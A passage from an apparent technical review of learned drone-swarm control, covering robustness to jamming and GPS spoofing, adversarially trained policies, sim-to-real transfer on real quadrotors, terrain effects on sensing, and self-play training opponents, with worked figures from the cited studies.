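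A single curve also does not show how loss rate and radio range interact. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) varied both for hand-written controllers that assign drones to places in a formation. The study's own controller tolerated losses of up to 60 percent at radio ranges of at least 12 of the simulator's distance units. At a range of 8 and a loss of 80 percent, it succeeded in 77 percent of runs, while a well-tuned auction-based controller succeeded in 7 percent. Controllers that seem equally robust when one condition worsens can therefore perform very differently when both do, as they would near a jammer.

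A swarm can also try to repair its network by moving. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (2026) trained a policy to bring the separated parts of a damaged swarm back into contact, and its success rate approached 100 percent in training and validation. Flying closer together is a good response when missing drones caused the split. If a jammer caused it, regrouping helps only when the drones meet far enough from the jammer, and a policy cannot choose such a meeting point without some information about where the jamming comes from.

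The review of mixed swarms describes drones that coordinate without exchanging messages, which makes them immune to jamming of radio links but less efficient. It also cites a study in which policies trained under simulated jamming had a 40 percent higher mission success rate than traditional protocols. Neither approach protects satellite navigation.

### HG-STR and the "100% kill rate"

A study led from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China simulated a drone swarm that searches several areas and attacks the targets it finds (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*). The researchers call their method heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning (HG-STR).

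The name refers to how each drone represents its surroundings. The drone builds a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with itself at the centre and other points for teammates, moving targets and areas to search. A graph can grow or shrink, so a teammate that drops out of contact need not be replaced with zeros, as it would be in a fixed-length list. A neural network then weighs each point by its type of relation to the drone, because a nearby teammate and a nearby target call for different responses.

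A gated recurrent unit, a network component that updates a stored summary at every step, partly makes up for missing information. It keeps information from before an interruption so that decisions do not swing back and forth when an observation disappears. Another learned component selects which of the few available messages to rely on. The upper layer then decides which target or area a drone should take and how much of its resources to commit, and a lower layer carries out the commands.

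In simulation, HG-STR had a task success rate of 94 percent with a very short radio range. Its completion rate was 37.14 percent higher than that of traditional rule-based methods, and it made each decision in milliseconds, while methods that optimize the whole plan took seconds. The 37.14 percent could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For example, if HG-STR completed 96 percent of tasks, the rule-based methods would have completed 70 percent in the first case and about 59 percent in the second.

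The importance of this advantage also depends on how good the hand-written rules are. In the hardest setting of *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, success rates for hand-written controllers ranged from 5 to 99 percent, and both extremes came from versions of the same auction method. The better version could reset its assignments and had tuned settings. A learned policy that beats the weaker version by a wide margin might still lose to the stronger one.

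The 94 percent figure is evidence that HG-STR can work with a sparse network, which is a real problem for swarms, but a short radio range differs from jamming. Two drones with short-range radios can always restore contact by flying closer together, and the policy can rely on this. In the half-watt jammer example, a drone 40 metres from the jammer could not hear a teammate 30 metres away, and its range would shrink further as it approached the jammer.

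The study's abstract reports 94 percent task success under weak connectivity. It does not include the "100% kill rate" mentioned in press reports. A kill rate is the share of targets destroyed, possibly in a single favourable scenario, whereas a task success rate is how often the swarm achieves what the task requires. The study reports only simulations, so neither number would come from combat or a real flight.

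### Missing and false satellite positions

Jamming leaves a drone's GPS receiver without a position, while spoofing gives it a false one that may look normal. The drone can detect a missing position and switch to another method of navigation, but it may have no reason to switch if the position is false.

Without satellites, a drone can estimate its movements by inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure acceleration, and software adds up the measurements to obtain velocity, then adds up velocity to obtain position. A constant accelerometer error b therefore produces a velocity error of bt after t seconds and a position error of

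½bt²

With b = 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, after one minute the velocity estimate is off by 0.6 metres a second and the position estimate by 18 metres. After five minutes, the errors are 3 metres a second and 450 metres. An error of only 0.06 degrees in the drone's estimate of its tilt has the same effect, because the software then counts a small part of gravity as sideways acceleration. These figures assume no correction. Cameras and other sensors can slow or remove the drift as long as they have something recognizable to observe.

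Drift is a bigger problem for a swarm than for a single aircraft, because each drone's sensors have their own errors. If two of the searchers drift in opposite directions at this rate, their estimate of the distance between them can be wrong by 36 metres after one minute. Each also broadcasts its drifting position estimate to the others if the radio still works.

False signals can instead cause a shared failure. If spoofing shifts the computed positions of all six searchers 50 metres east, the differences between their positions stay correct, so they still avoid one another and stay in formation. But they all search strips 50 metres away from the ones they record. A test that counted only collisions between drones would not detect this error.

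Simulators do not always distinguish these cases. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning-Driven Jellyfish Search Optimizer for Cooperative Multi-UAV Path Planning* (Alotaibi and BinSaeedan, 2026) models GPS jamming as random noise added to positions, and treats jamming and loss of communication as independent random events. The system produced collision-free paths in all 160 runs, across four difficulty levels. However, random noise resembles a poor satellite fix more than a missing one, and it lacks the steady direction of drift or spoofing. The system is also a central route planner whose learned part chooses between search modes of an optimization program, so the result does not show how a swarm policy would react in flight.

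### Delivery drones that cannot trust their positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) analyses false positions mathematically and plots performance against them. In its simulations, civil delivery drones fly along two routes, each about 10 kilometres long, that cross and later merge. Every drone broadcasts its GPS position, so a false position misleads both that drone and nearby drones.

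All the drones run the same policy, trained with PPO. Once a second, it raises or lowers the drone's speed by 2.57 metres a second or leaves it unchanged. Its input is the drone's own state and the states of up to five others within 500 metres. The drones cannot leave their routes, and the simulator treats them as moving points, without modelling rotors or tilt. A *near mid-air collision* occurs when two drones come within 100 metres of each other.

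At each step, the simulator has probability R of replacing the true observation with a false one. The false observation can differ from the true one by up to 60 metres in each horizontal coordinate, 2 metres a second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. These limits come from errors reported in cities. The reward always depends on the drones' true positions, because those determine whether they collide.

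To choose the false observation, the method uses the critic's estimate of future reward. For every entry in the observation, it calculates the slope of that estimate, meaning how much the estimate would change if the entry increased slightly. It then moves each entry as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the estimate:

false observation = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

Here S is the true observation, V is the critic's estimate, ∇V(S) is the list of slopes and κ is the list of limits. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.001 for each metre added to one position entry. The method reduces that entry by 60 metres, which lowers the estimate by 0.06. If the estimate falls by 0.004 for each degree added to a heading, the method adds 5 degrees, which lowers the estimate by another 0.02. Each entry contributes separately, so the method can calculate the slopes once instead of searching through every combination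 of errors.

This shortcut assumes that the critic's estimate changes linearly around the true observation. Zongo and colleagues prove that if the slope changes smoothly, the approximation error grows with the square of the allowed disturbance, so the formula is accurate for small disturbances. But a disturbance of 60 metres is large compared with a collision threshold of 100 metres, and the slope may change considerably over that distance.

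The "worst case" here is the false observation that the critic scores lowest, which is usually one that shows a dangerous situation. It may not be the one that leads to the most collisions, because a drone that wrongly observes danger only changes speed unnecessarily. An enemy who wanted collisions might well prefer to make danger look like safety, so that a drone takes no action when another is approaching.

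Training has two phases. The policy first learns with true observations, and the researchers keep a frozen copy of it and its critic. A second version then trains with false observations at values of R between 0 and 0.5, with two small penalties. One discourages it from choosing different actions for the true and false versions of the same situation. Without this penalty, performance fell sharply once more than about half of the observations were false. The other keeps its behaviour on true observations close to that of the frozen copy. When this one was removed, near-collisions were frequent even with true positions.

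The penalty for inconsistent actions also gives a limit on lost performance. Let B be the average difference between the policy's action probabilities on true and false observations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they are identical. Let Q be the largest value, positive or negative, that any action can have. A standard inequality limits the total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities to √(B/2). Changing the probabilities by that much can change the expected value by at most 2Q times the distance, or Q√(2B). Each later step has probability R of being corrupted, and discounting reduces its weight, so the total expected loss is at most

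γR/(1−γ) · Q√(2B)

For a fixed B, this limit is proportional to R, so doubling the share of false observations doubles the limit. But the limit is informative only when B is very small. With the study's discount factor, γ = 0.99, and R = 0.35, the limit is about 0.49Q when B is 0.0001. When B is 0.01, it is 4.9Q, although no loss can exceed 2Q. The limit applies to the loss of expected reward, which combines collisions with other costs, and does not directly limit the number of collisions.

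Zongo and colleagues then tested both policies with different shares of false observations, averaging over 100 simulated episodes for each:

| Share of false observations | Near mid-air collisions, ordinary policy | Near mid-air collisions, policy trained with false observations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 25% | Near zero | Near zero |
| About 25 to 35% | Rising steeply | Near zero |
| 95% | About 18 per episode | About 5 per episode |

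In this simulation, the two policies were about equally safe when positions were true. With the extra protection, flight stayed nearly collision-free until about 35 percent of observations were false, compared with about 25 percent without it. The difference was larger under heavy corruption, but five near-collisions per episode would still be unacceptable for delivery traffic.

The assumption that each observation is true or false independently of the last makes the task much easier. Even when 35 percent of observations are false, a drone has a 65 percent chance of receiving a true one the next second. The chance that any given ten consecutive observations are all false is about 1 in 36,000. A real spoofer may slowly lead a receiver off course and keep the false position consistent for minutes. Zongo and colleagues state this limitation and expect their method's advantage to shrink as attacks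 become more persistent.

They also compare their policy only with one trained without false positions. The experiment therefore shows that training with false observations helps, but not that their formula works better than ordinary random noise. Messages always arrive on time in their simulator, so they don't test false positions and lost links together, which a jammer could cause.

### When robustness does not carry over to spoofing

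Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, tested the kind of persistent error that Zongo and colleagues left out. They simulated a single drone, not a swarm, using a learned policy to fly to a goal among obstacles moving on set paths. The drone calculates its distance to the goal and to each obstacle from its own satellite-derived position, so a false position shifts all of these distances together.

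In the main test, spoofing added a constant offset to the drone's position throughout each flight. A flight counted as successful if the drone reached its goal within 500 steps. Among policies trained by established robust methods, the best succeeded in about 20 to 24 percent of flights, depending on traffic density, and three others failed almost every time. An ordinary policy with no robustness training did better than all of them, but far worse than the researchers' own method, which succeeded in about 99 to 100 percent of flights.

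Two of the robust methods trained policies against an adversary that interferes with the drone's actions, and others trained them with bounded errors in the observations. A policy may learn to use later observations to correct an error that changes from step to step, but when the offset is constant, later observations contain the same error. Panda and colleagues conclude that robustness to the disturbance used in training does not necessarily carry over to a spoofing attack with a different structure.

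Part of the difference may also come from how the test measures success. Panda and colleagues note that training against interference tends to make policies more cautious. A cautious drone that takes long detours can run out of steps even if it is not badly misled, and the test counts this as a failure. A drone that passes close to an obstacle still succeeds if it reaches its goal in time. The success rates of 20 percent and 99 percent therefore measure how often drones arrived on time and give little information about how safely they flew.

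Their own method, curriculum adaptation, starts with a robust policy and exposes it to false observations that grow stronger in small stages. During training, a critic estimates future reward, and its prediction error is the difference between the reward it expected and its updated estimate after the next step. At each stage, training sorts the errors from the current and previous stages by size and reduces the average gap between the two sorted lists. This is meant to let the policy adapt to stronger disturbances without losing the estimates of future reward that its earlier behaviour depended on.

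This training did not include the spoofing attack, so near-perfect success under it is evidence that some robustness can carry over. But the researchers did use spoofing to choose the policy. They compared versions from three stages by how well they avoided conflicts under a constant spoofed offset, and kept the middle one. They left tests with independently trained copies to future work, so the result may depend on one successful training run.

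A second attack gradually shifted the drone's apparent position away from the nearest obstacle, making the obstacle seem farther away than it was. Most flights still reached the goal, so the policies could not be distinguished by success rate. The adapted policy's median flight took up to about 22 percent fewer steps than that of the best robust alternative, and the adapted policy earned the highest rewards.

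Panda and colleagues prove that a new attack can reduce performance by only a limited amount if the critic's prediction errors remain similar to those in the last stage of training. Designers can check this condition only for attacks that they can simulate or have already recorded. For an unknown attack, they would have to assume that the condition holds.

### The jammer inside the simulator

Two papers can both report success "under jamming" even though their simulated jammers have very little in common. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, five drones relay messages between pairs of ground vehicles on a square 120 metres wide, while two jammers 8.5 metres apart transmit at half a watt each. Lourenço and Grilo list a jammer power of 100 dBm, or ten million watts, and a power of a tenth of a watt for each drone.

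Nguyen and colleagues report about 50 percent more data throughput than hand-written rules achieved, with almost no collisions. They also found that the drones learned, without being programmed to, to position themselves where they could limit interference and stay in contact with the vehicles. But the jammers never move and every drone observes its own position, so the policy may have learned only which part of this map to avoid, not how to respond to a jammer somewhere else. Testing it with the jammers in new places would show whether it can. All the results also come from a single training run.

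Lourenço and Grilo give their reinforcement learning policy the jammer's position as an input, so it can learn where to fly and how to turn an antenna to receive less interference. A swarm in the field would first have to locate the jammer, perhaps while several of its drones can no longer exchange measurements. In the same study, models that learned by copying solutions from an optimization program reproduced its formations but performed poorly when conditions became more dynamic or constrained.

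Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments*, point out that real sources of interference can change their location, power, direction and strategy. In combat, the enemy can make these changes in response to what the drones do. Designers can add moving jammers and longer interruptions to a simulator, and can use an automated search to look for the combinations that cause the most failures. Both would improve on simulations that treat each lost message as independent, but they cover only effects that the simulator can produce. For example, a search through jammer positions will not uncover a failure that begins in a radio component nobody modelled.

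Simulation works well for comparing policies under the same modelled disturbance. When Zongo and colleagues subject two policies to the same rates of false observations, the difference in near-collisions is good evidence that one policy handles those errors better. It does not predict how many near-collisions a different attack would cause, and even the ranking of the policies may change. For example, the ordinary policy outperformed the robust alternatives under a constant false offset.

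## Flights with real drones: hardware, sensors and unfamiliar terrain

A policy that outperforms others in one simulator may not do so on real drones, where all the effects missing from the simulator act at once. Still, several groups have flown small teams of real drones on short flights using policies trained only in simulation.

### What has transferred

In an early demonstration, *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Batra, Huang and colleagues trained a policy in simulation, copied it onto small quadrotors and flew them with no further training. The simulated swarms chased targets and avoided moving obstacles, while the real flights covered simpler tasks, holding position and swapping places.

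A 2024 follow-up from the same group added obstacles to the real flights. According to Chiu and colleagues, it used motion capture to locate both the drones and the obstacles. Motion capture replaces GPS and is far more precise, so the test doesn't show how the drones would perform when GPS is denied. Chiu and colleagues also sort 26 earlier multi-drone systems by the outside equipment they need. Only four located drones and obstacles with onboard sensors alone. Most of the 26 used hand-written planners.

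The six drones in *LEARN* flew without motion capture. Each estimated its movement from its measured height and a downward-facing optical flow sensor, which tracks how the ground shifts between images. All computing ran on a processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. Chiu and colleagues flew the team in a warehouse and outdoors, along a ten-metre course through six random layouts of obstacles, most of them 61 centimetres thick. They report speeds of up to 2 metres a second and an average position error below 10 centimetres. In another test, four drones swapped places through openings in a line of obstacles. The drones shared an opening when it was half a metre wide, but used different ones when the openings were 30 centimetres wide.

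These flights are good evidence that a learned swarm policy can transfer to real hardware with onboard sensing. They reveal little about how reliably it does so, because Chiu and colleagues describe the collision rate only as "near zero" and don't give the number of flights or collisions. In simulation, whole teams of eight succeeded 88 percent of the time on the straight course and 48 percent of the time when the drones had to cross paths. A real team with the same 88 percent success rate would have a 46 percent chance of completing six flights in a row without a failure, so a handful of clean flights can't show whether performance fell below the simulated level.

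The conditions were also mild. Chiu and colleagues warn that strong wind, fast-moving obstacles, people or other robots could make the policy fail. The drones did not need a satellite signal, but they relied on radio to broadcast their positions and velocities 50 times a second.

### Physical causes of the gap

*Rotor wash* is the one cause that exists only in groups. A drone that passes beneath another loses lift and may tip over in the uneven flow. For a hovering drone, a standard formula gives the speed of the air at the rotors:

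v = √(mg / 2ρA)

A hovering drone pushes air down through its rotors at a speed of about v = √(mg/(2ρA)), where m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air and A is the total area the rotors sweep. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, flew a single 820-gram quadrotor with five-inch propellers. For that drone, v is about 8 metres a second, and in ideal theory the air reaches twice that speed further down. Real wash mixes with the surrounding air and slows, but another drone flying close below would still meet a strong downward wind.

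Designers can model rotor wash, as Geles and colleagues did for their racing drones. In *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, Mednikov and Gal (2026) cite an earlier method that learns the forces between neighbouring drones from flight data. This force depends on where a drone's neighbours are and how hard their rotors are working, so data from a drone flying alone do not capture it.

*Battery drain* is easier to handle, at least for one aircraft. If thrust rises with the square of the voltage, a fall from 16.8 to 14.8 volts, within the normal range of a four-cell battery, removes 22 percent of it. Wu and colleagues left the battery out of the simulator and corrected for it on the drone, using this relation:

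thrust = a · Vᵇ · (c·u² + (1−c)·u)

V is the battery voltage and u is the throttle, from 0 to 1. To find a, b and c, they hung increasing weights on the drone and recorded voltage and throttle as it hovered from a full battery to an empty one. A hovering drone's thrust equals its weight, so each reading could be matched to a known thrust. The policy can then output a desired thrust, and the software calculates the throttle needed to produce it at the current voltage. Each drone needs its own calibration, which becomes a large job for a hundred drones. Cold or ageing batteries may also not match the fitted curve.

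Delays inside the drone are fairly regular, so a simulator can reproduce them. Wu and colleagues made the simulated drone respond to an average of slightly older commands and fitted the lag to recordings of the real drone. The real drone took about 20 milliseconds to respond to a commanded rotation. At its maximum rotation rate of 6 radians a second, it turns about 7 degrees in that time. They also measured the camera and neural network delays and added both to the simulator.

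Communication delays between drones depend on the radio. Chiu and colleagues cut the rate of position messages in simulation from 50 a second to 5 and found no clear loss of performance. Their drones flew at about half a metre a second, so a teammate moved only 10 centimetres between messages at the lower rate. At 10 metres a second, a teammate would move 2 metres between messages, and 5 messages a second might not be enough.

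Random *sensor noise* is simple to simulate, but noise caused by the particular aircraft is harder. In *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance*, Hickling, Wynne and colleagues (2026) flew two drones that mapped their surroundings with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Reflections from the drone's own structure appeared on the map as obstacles right beside it, and the researchers had to filter them out for both the policy and the safety software. In *LEARN*, the simulated distance sensors could not detect other drones, so a real sensor that detected a teammate would have produced readings that never occurred in training. The onboard software replaced those readings with the maximum distance of 2 metres.

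*Calibration errors* are constant differences between the simulated drone and the real one, such as a wrong mass or a slightly different camera lens. They vary between drones of the same model, so measuring one drone isn't enough to correct them across a swarm. One way to limit their effect is to have the policy choose velocities and let a conventional autopilot control the rotors. Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a simulated drone of 0.75 kilograms and flew it on a commercial one that weighed over 7. The manufacturer's autopilot already suited the heavy drone, so the policy had to compensate for much less of the difference. The drawback is reduced agility, because a policy that commands velocities cannot control the aircraft's tilt directly.

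### Courses completed in simulation but not on hardware

Wu and colleagues describe the failures in their flights in unusual detail. They tried to fly one drone, 38 centimetres wide and 10 high, through a tilted rectangular opening of 20 by 60 centimetres. The drone had to roll to match the tilt of the opening, with 5 centimetres to spare above and below.

Training had two stages. The first policy learned through reinforcement, with exact information about the edges of the opening and the drone's velocity. A second policy then learned to reproduce the first policy's actions from camera images, the drone's roll and pitch, and its own previous action. The second policy flew the real drone without any measurement of position or velocity, so it had to infer the drone's motion from a memory of earlier observations.

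With one real opening, the drone succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at tilts of up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper ones. Openings that required it to pitch forward or back were harder: it succeeded in all 15 attempts at 30 degrees but only 11 of 15 at 60 degrees.

The researchers then built courses with two or three openings in close succession. The hardest type requires the drone to shift sideways between openings while changing its tilt by almost 70 degrees. Policies trained for one such course passed all three openings in 94.5 percent of simulated attempts. The real drone also completed the course, but in some trials it passed the first opening and then struck the short edge of the second or third. Wu and colleagues give examples of these failures but no failure rate.

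The illustrated failures come from a hybrid test in which a real drone flew through an empty room. Motion capture measured its position, and a computer used this to generate the images its camera would have recorded if the openings had been there. The drone "struck" an edge if its recorded path crossed it. This setup prevents collisions from damaging drones. It also helps narrow down the cause of the failures, because the policy received clean synthetic images, so poor lighting or a cluttered background cannot explain them.

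Wu and colleagues think the failures arise partly because small errors add up, leaving the drone slightly further off course after each opening. However, they found no significant difference between the real and simulated drones just after the first opening, even in trials that failed later. They suggest two further causes. The policy's memory may have diverged from what it would have been in simulation, because it depends on the whole history of observations, not only the drone's present state. The course also leaves little room for recovery. A drone can correct its approach to a single opening, but when openings follow one another, the exit from one largely determines the approach to the next.

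Wu and colleagues present both causes as hypotheses. Comparing the network's internal values on matched real and simulated flights would directly test the first. If it is right, the common practice of checking a simulator by comparing simulated and real flight paths is too weak, because the paths can agree closely while the policy is already preparing different actions.

The team trained policies with speed limits of 3, 4 and 5 metres a second, and one with no limit, which reached about 6.5. In simulation, the policies with exact information kept succeeding at higher speeds, but those that used the camera fell further behind them as speed increased. Performance in real flights also fell. The camera supplies 60 images a second, so the drone travels about 7 centimetres between images at 4 metres a second and about 11 at 6.5.

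### A team that needed real flight data

Hickling and colleagues report that a policy for several drones did not transfer well by itself. A run succeeded only if two drones both reached their separate goals among obstacles without a collision. The drones merged their lidar measurements into a shared map, and each received the part around its own position. In simulated corridors, the learned policy succeeded in 90.3 percent of runs. A\*, a standard route planner, succeeded in 55 percent, partly because it handled the other drone poorly.

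The same policy was less stable on the real drones. Hickling and colleagues attribute this to false sensor readings, delays in the motors' response, calibration errors and differences between the simulated and real surroundings. They give no success rate for these flights, so how much performance fell is unknown.

To adapt the policy, they let a cautious controller based on A\* fly the drones through several layouts in their arena. They recorded the policy's inputs alongside the controller's commands, then adjusted the policy to reduce the average squared difference

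|π(o) − a\*|²

where π(o) is the policy's action for the observation o and a\* is the controller's command. A small amount of this tuning helped. The best version appeared early, and longer tuning tended to make real flight worse, even though it went on training the policy to match recordings of successful real flights.

The paper does not establish why, but two weaknesses in the method could explain this result. The recordings contain only situations that the cautious controller got into, so further tuning may erase what the policy learned in simulation about handling other situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell analysed this weakness of imitation learning. The controller was also related to a planner that the policy had easily beaten in simulation, so copying the controller more closely could remove what made the policy better.

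After tuning, the pair completed ten runs in each of five layouts without a collision or human intervention. In the tightest layout, one drone waited while the other cleared a narrow passage, although nobody had programmed which should go first. Fifty successes in 50 runs is strong evidence by the standards of this field. If the runs are independent, a system that fails 6 percent of the time would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing all 50.

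However, the result applies to the whole system rather than the policy alone, because a separate safety program kept the drones apart and away from obstacles. On one course, it pushed a drone onto a wider path. The researchers chose the best of several tuned versions, and the tuning data came from the same 13-by-8-metre arena as the tests. The drones flew without satellite positioning or motion capture, using lidar and motion sensors to track their positions. The flights are therefore relevant to GPS denial indoors, where walls are always close enough for lidar to detect.

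### How the remedies compare

No study has tested all the remedies on the same drones, and the evidence for them differs in kind as well as in strength.

| Remedy | Where the researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | One real drone with synthetic images (Wu and colleagues) | Success dropped markedly at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees when they removed either of two kinds |
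| System identification | The same drone | No separate measurement of its effect |
| Learned correction to the simulator | From one simulator to another, 3 to 18 drones (Mednikov and Gal) | Better than no correction in 24 of 24 cases |
| Fine-tuning on real data | Two real drones indoors (Hickling and colleagues) | 50 successes in 50 runs, with no figure for flight before tuning |
| Many crude simulators | A research plan (Noorani and colleagues) | No flight results |

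In tests by Wu and colleagues, removing either of two kinds of domain randomization damaged the policy that flew by camera but had little effect on the policy with exact information. One was a random push on the simulated drone that lasted a third of a second. The other temporarily made the drone respond too strongly or too weakly to commands. Errors in the simulated physics thus seem to do more harm when the drone's own position and speed are uncertain. Results obtained with motion capture may therefore understate how much randomization a swarm needs if it must fly without satellite navigation.

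Randomizing the length of the control delay made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the short delay, which let the policy correct itself almost immediately. They had also measured the delay, so system identification may partly explain the result. Designers have less reason to randomize an effect they can measure accurately than one that changes between flights or aircraft.

"Calibrate Once", the study by Mednikov and Gal, concerns a learned correction. It starts with a fast, crude simulator that treats each drone as a point with mass. Such a point changes direction more readily than a real aircraft, which first has to rotate. A slower and more precise simulator, fitted to measurements of a real quadrotor, plays the part of reality. A conventional controller flies one drone at a time in the precise simulator, and a small set of networks learns the difference between the acceleration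 there and the one the crude simulator predicts. Training then takes place in the crude simulator with this correction added at every step:

corrected acceleration = crude acceleration + learned correction

The correction has a fixed limit because a network can produce absurd values in states its data did not cover, and adding these at every step can make the simulation break down.

Mednikov and Gal tested four tasks, such as circling in formation, with teams of 3, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18 drones, for a total of 24 combinations. Their policies earned more reward than policies trained without the correction in all 24 combinations, and more than policies trained from scratch in the precise simulator in 22 of them. The strongest alternative, a policy trained in the crude simulator and then fine-tuned in the precise one, was about 22 percent better than theirs with three drones but less than 1 percent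 better with twelve or more. Large teams crashed so often while training in the precise simulator that the policies learned less from it.

In a comparison using teams of 3, 7 and 12 drones, about 32 ten-second calibration flights, or some five minutes in all, gave results within roughly 10 to 15 percent of those from the full sets of 240 to 780 flights. The researchers also made the drones 20 percent heavier, added drag or applied a steady wind. After 20 new calibration flights and further training, the policies recovered most of their performance on one of the two tasks tested and much of it on the other. A military unit could use this method only if it could make such flights under the new conditions and had time to retrain the policies before the mission.

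All of these tests transferred policies from one simulator to another, without physical drones. The more precise simulator has no sensor noise and gives the same outcome every time. The correction also depends only on a drone's own motion, so it cannot represent rotor wash from teammates. The study is good evidence that a simulator that needs little compute, with a small correction, can replace a compute-heavy one for training large teams, but how those teams would fly in reality is still unknown.

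Noorani and colleagues, who set out the aims of DARPA's TIAMAT programme, propose training policies in many crude simulators and only a few precise ones. They argue that a policy trained mostly in one precise simulator can fit too closely to that simulator's physics, and that the training may take too long for a 24-hour military planning cycle. The proposed simulators would differ in appearance and physics but share "semantic anchors", concepts that keep their meaning across settings. Doors, for example, look different but all give access to a room. A policy that relies on such concepts might carry over to a place that no simulator depicts.

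This is a hypothesis, and the programme's planned competitions will test it on four-legged robots and racing cars, not on drone swarms. Mednikov and Gal's results are only indirect evidence. A single crude simulator without a correction did worse in all 24 of their cases, so crudeness is a handicap, but TIAMAT relies on variety, which a single crude simulator lacks. A fair test would give both approaches the same computing time and then fly their policies in a place that neither had covered.

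Of these remedies, only domain randomization has been tested on a real drone by comparing results with and without it. Fine-tuning has the best success record on a team of real drones, but it requires flights in conditions like those of the mission, and such flights may be impossible behind enemy lines.

### Terrain, light and visual positioning

Unfamiliar terrain affects a drone mainly through its sensors. Many outdoor drones measure depth with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates its distance from the shift between them:

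distance = f · B / shift

Suppose the distance between the cameras, B, is 12 centimetres and the focal length, f, is 350 pixels. An object 5 metres away then shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images, and an error of half a pixel puts it between 4.7 and 5.3 metres away. At 20 metres the shift is 2.1 pixels, and the same error puts the object between 16 and 26 metres away.

The method also depends on recognizing the same point in two images. Leaves in dense foliage look alike, so the software may match the wrong ones, and a bare twig can be too thin to detect. Fresh snow and still water offer almost nothing to match. Low sun can blind one camera more than the other, and the longer exposures needed in dim light blur the image. Infrared distance sensors, such as those in *LEARN*, avoid the matching problem, but infrared from the sun shortens their range. Falling snow can register as nearby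 obstacles on both these sensors and lidar.

Visual positioning has related problems. *Visual-inertial odometry* tracks landmarks from one image to the next and combines this with motion sensor data to estimate how far the drone has moved. Featureless ground gives it little to track, and grass moving in the wind can look like movement of the drone. Small errors also accumulate, so the estimated position drifts. Matching the camera's view against stored aerial images instead stops the drift, but snow or bare trees may make a place unrecognizable on a map recorded in summer. A change of season affects odometry only if the new surface is harder to track.

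Dutta and colleagues tested learned flight outdoors with a single drone. The drone measured depth with two cameras, tracked its position with visual-inertial odometry, and had to fly around pillars to a goal about 25 metres away. They flew it in an open field and in a courtyard with sloping ground, trees and a pond, in crosswinds of up to 14 kilometres an hour. During training they had blurred the simulated depth images, and they found that this blurring most closely matched the errors at the edges of real objects outdoors.

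The drone succeeded in 18 of 18 trials with visual positioning and in 6 of 6 with GPS, at an average speed of about 2.6 metres a second. No trial ended in a collision. With a true failure rate of 15 percent, about one in 20 sets of 18 trials would have no failures. The outdoor speed limit of 3 metres a second was also well within the policy's abilities. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 98.9 percent of runs with that limit, but in 87.8 percent with a limit of 6 metres a second.

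The perfect record depends on counting a trial as a success if the drone stopped within a metre of the goal according to its own positioning device. By tape measure, drones using visual positioning stopped an average of 2.27 metres away, compared with 0.81 metres for those using GPS. The average was above one metre in each of the nine pairs of visual trials, so at least one trial in each pair stopped too far away. At least nine of the 18 visual trials would therefore have failed by tape measure, although the policy avoided every obstacle.

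Without GPS, a drone can still avoid a pillar, because the depth camera measures the pillar's relative position afresh in each image. To reach a destination, however, the drone must estimate its own position on the ground, and errors in that estimate persist. The odometry drifted by up to 3 metres on flights of about nine seconds. If the average error of 2.27 metres grew in proportion to distance, a ten-minute flight at the same speed would end about 150 metres from its goal. Drift may not grow that steadily, and better equipment would reduce it.

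Wu and colleagues measured the effect of a changed visual scene more directly. In most of their flights, the frame around the opening glowed in a bright colour, which made it easy for the software to detect. They then switched to an unlit frame in front of three backgrounds and trained a second network to find it. That network had never processed images from these places, and it sometimes missed part of the frame or mistook background clutter for it. The drone still succeeded in most trials from 2 to 4 metres away, but it failed more often from longer distances and oblique angles. An early error in detecting the frame put the drone on a poor path, and it had little time to correct course before reaching the opening.

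These backgrounds were a small change compared with going from a summer field to a snow-covered forest. Dutta and colleagues flew outdoors at two sites and did not compare seasons or regions, so their success rate does not measure how much such a change would reduce accuracy. Measuring that loss would require flying the same drone along the same route in different seasons, and along similar routes in other regions, while GPS recorded its true path without guiding it.

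## Contests against unfamiliar opponents and teammates

Unlike weather and terrain, opponents and teammates respond to what a drone does. A policy can therefore fail even in good light and on well-modelled hardware because another aircraft behaves in a way that never occurred in training. Researchers have studied this mainly through racing and pursuit games, which have clear winners and suit both simulators and small real drones.

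### What training opponents leave untested

The simplest training opponent follows a fixed script, such as flying away from the nearest pursuer. The learner can become very good at beating that script, but it gets no practice against an opponent that feints, dives or doubles back, so it may lose to one that does.

In *self-play*, a policy trains against a copy of itself or, in a game with unequal roles, against an opposing policy that learns alongside it. Each side's progress makes the game harder for the other, so the designers don't have to write a strong opponent by hand. But a policy that trains only against the latest version of its opponent may forget how to beat earlier ones, and the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. A common remedy is to save frozen copies of past opponents and keep training against them throughout. Self-play also leaves out any tactic that neither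 side had a reason to try.

Gavin and Bronz compared these options in simulation, with three pursuers chasing one evader. They ran 10,000 episodes per pairing and counted a catch only if it happened within ten seconds and without a crash.

| Pursuers' training opponent | Caught the scripted evader | Caught an evader trained against the latest pursuers | Caught the strongest evader |
|---|---|---|---|
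| Scripted evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest learned evader | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
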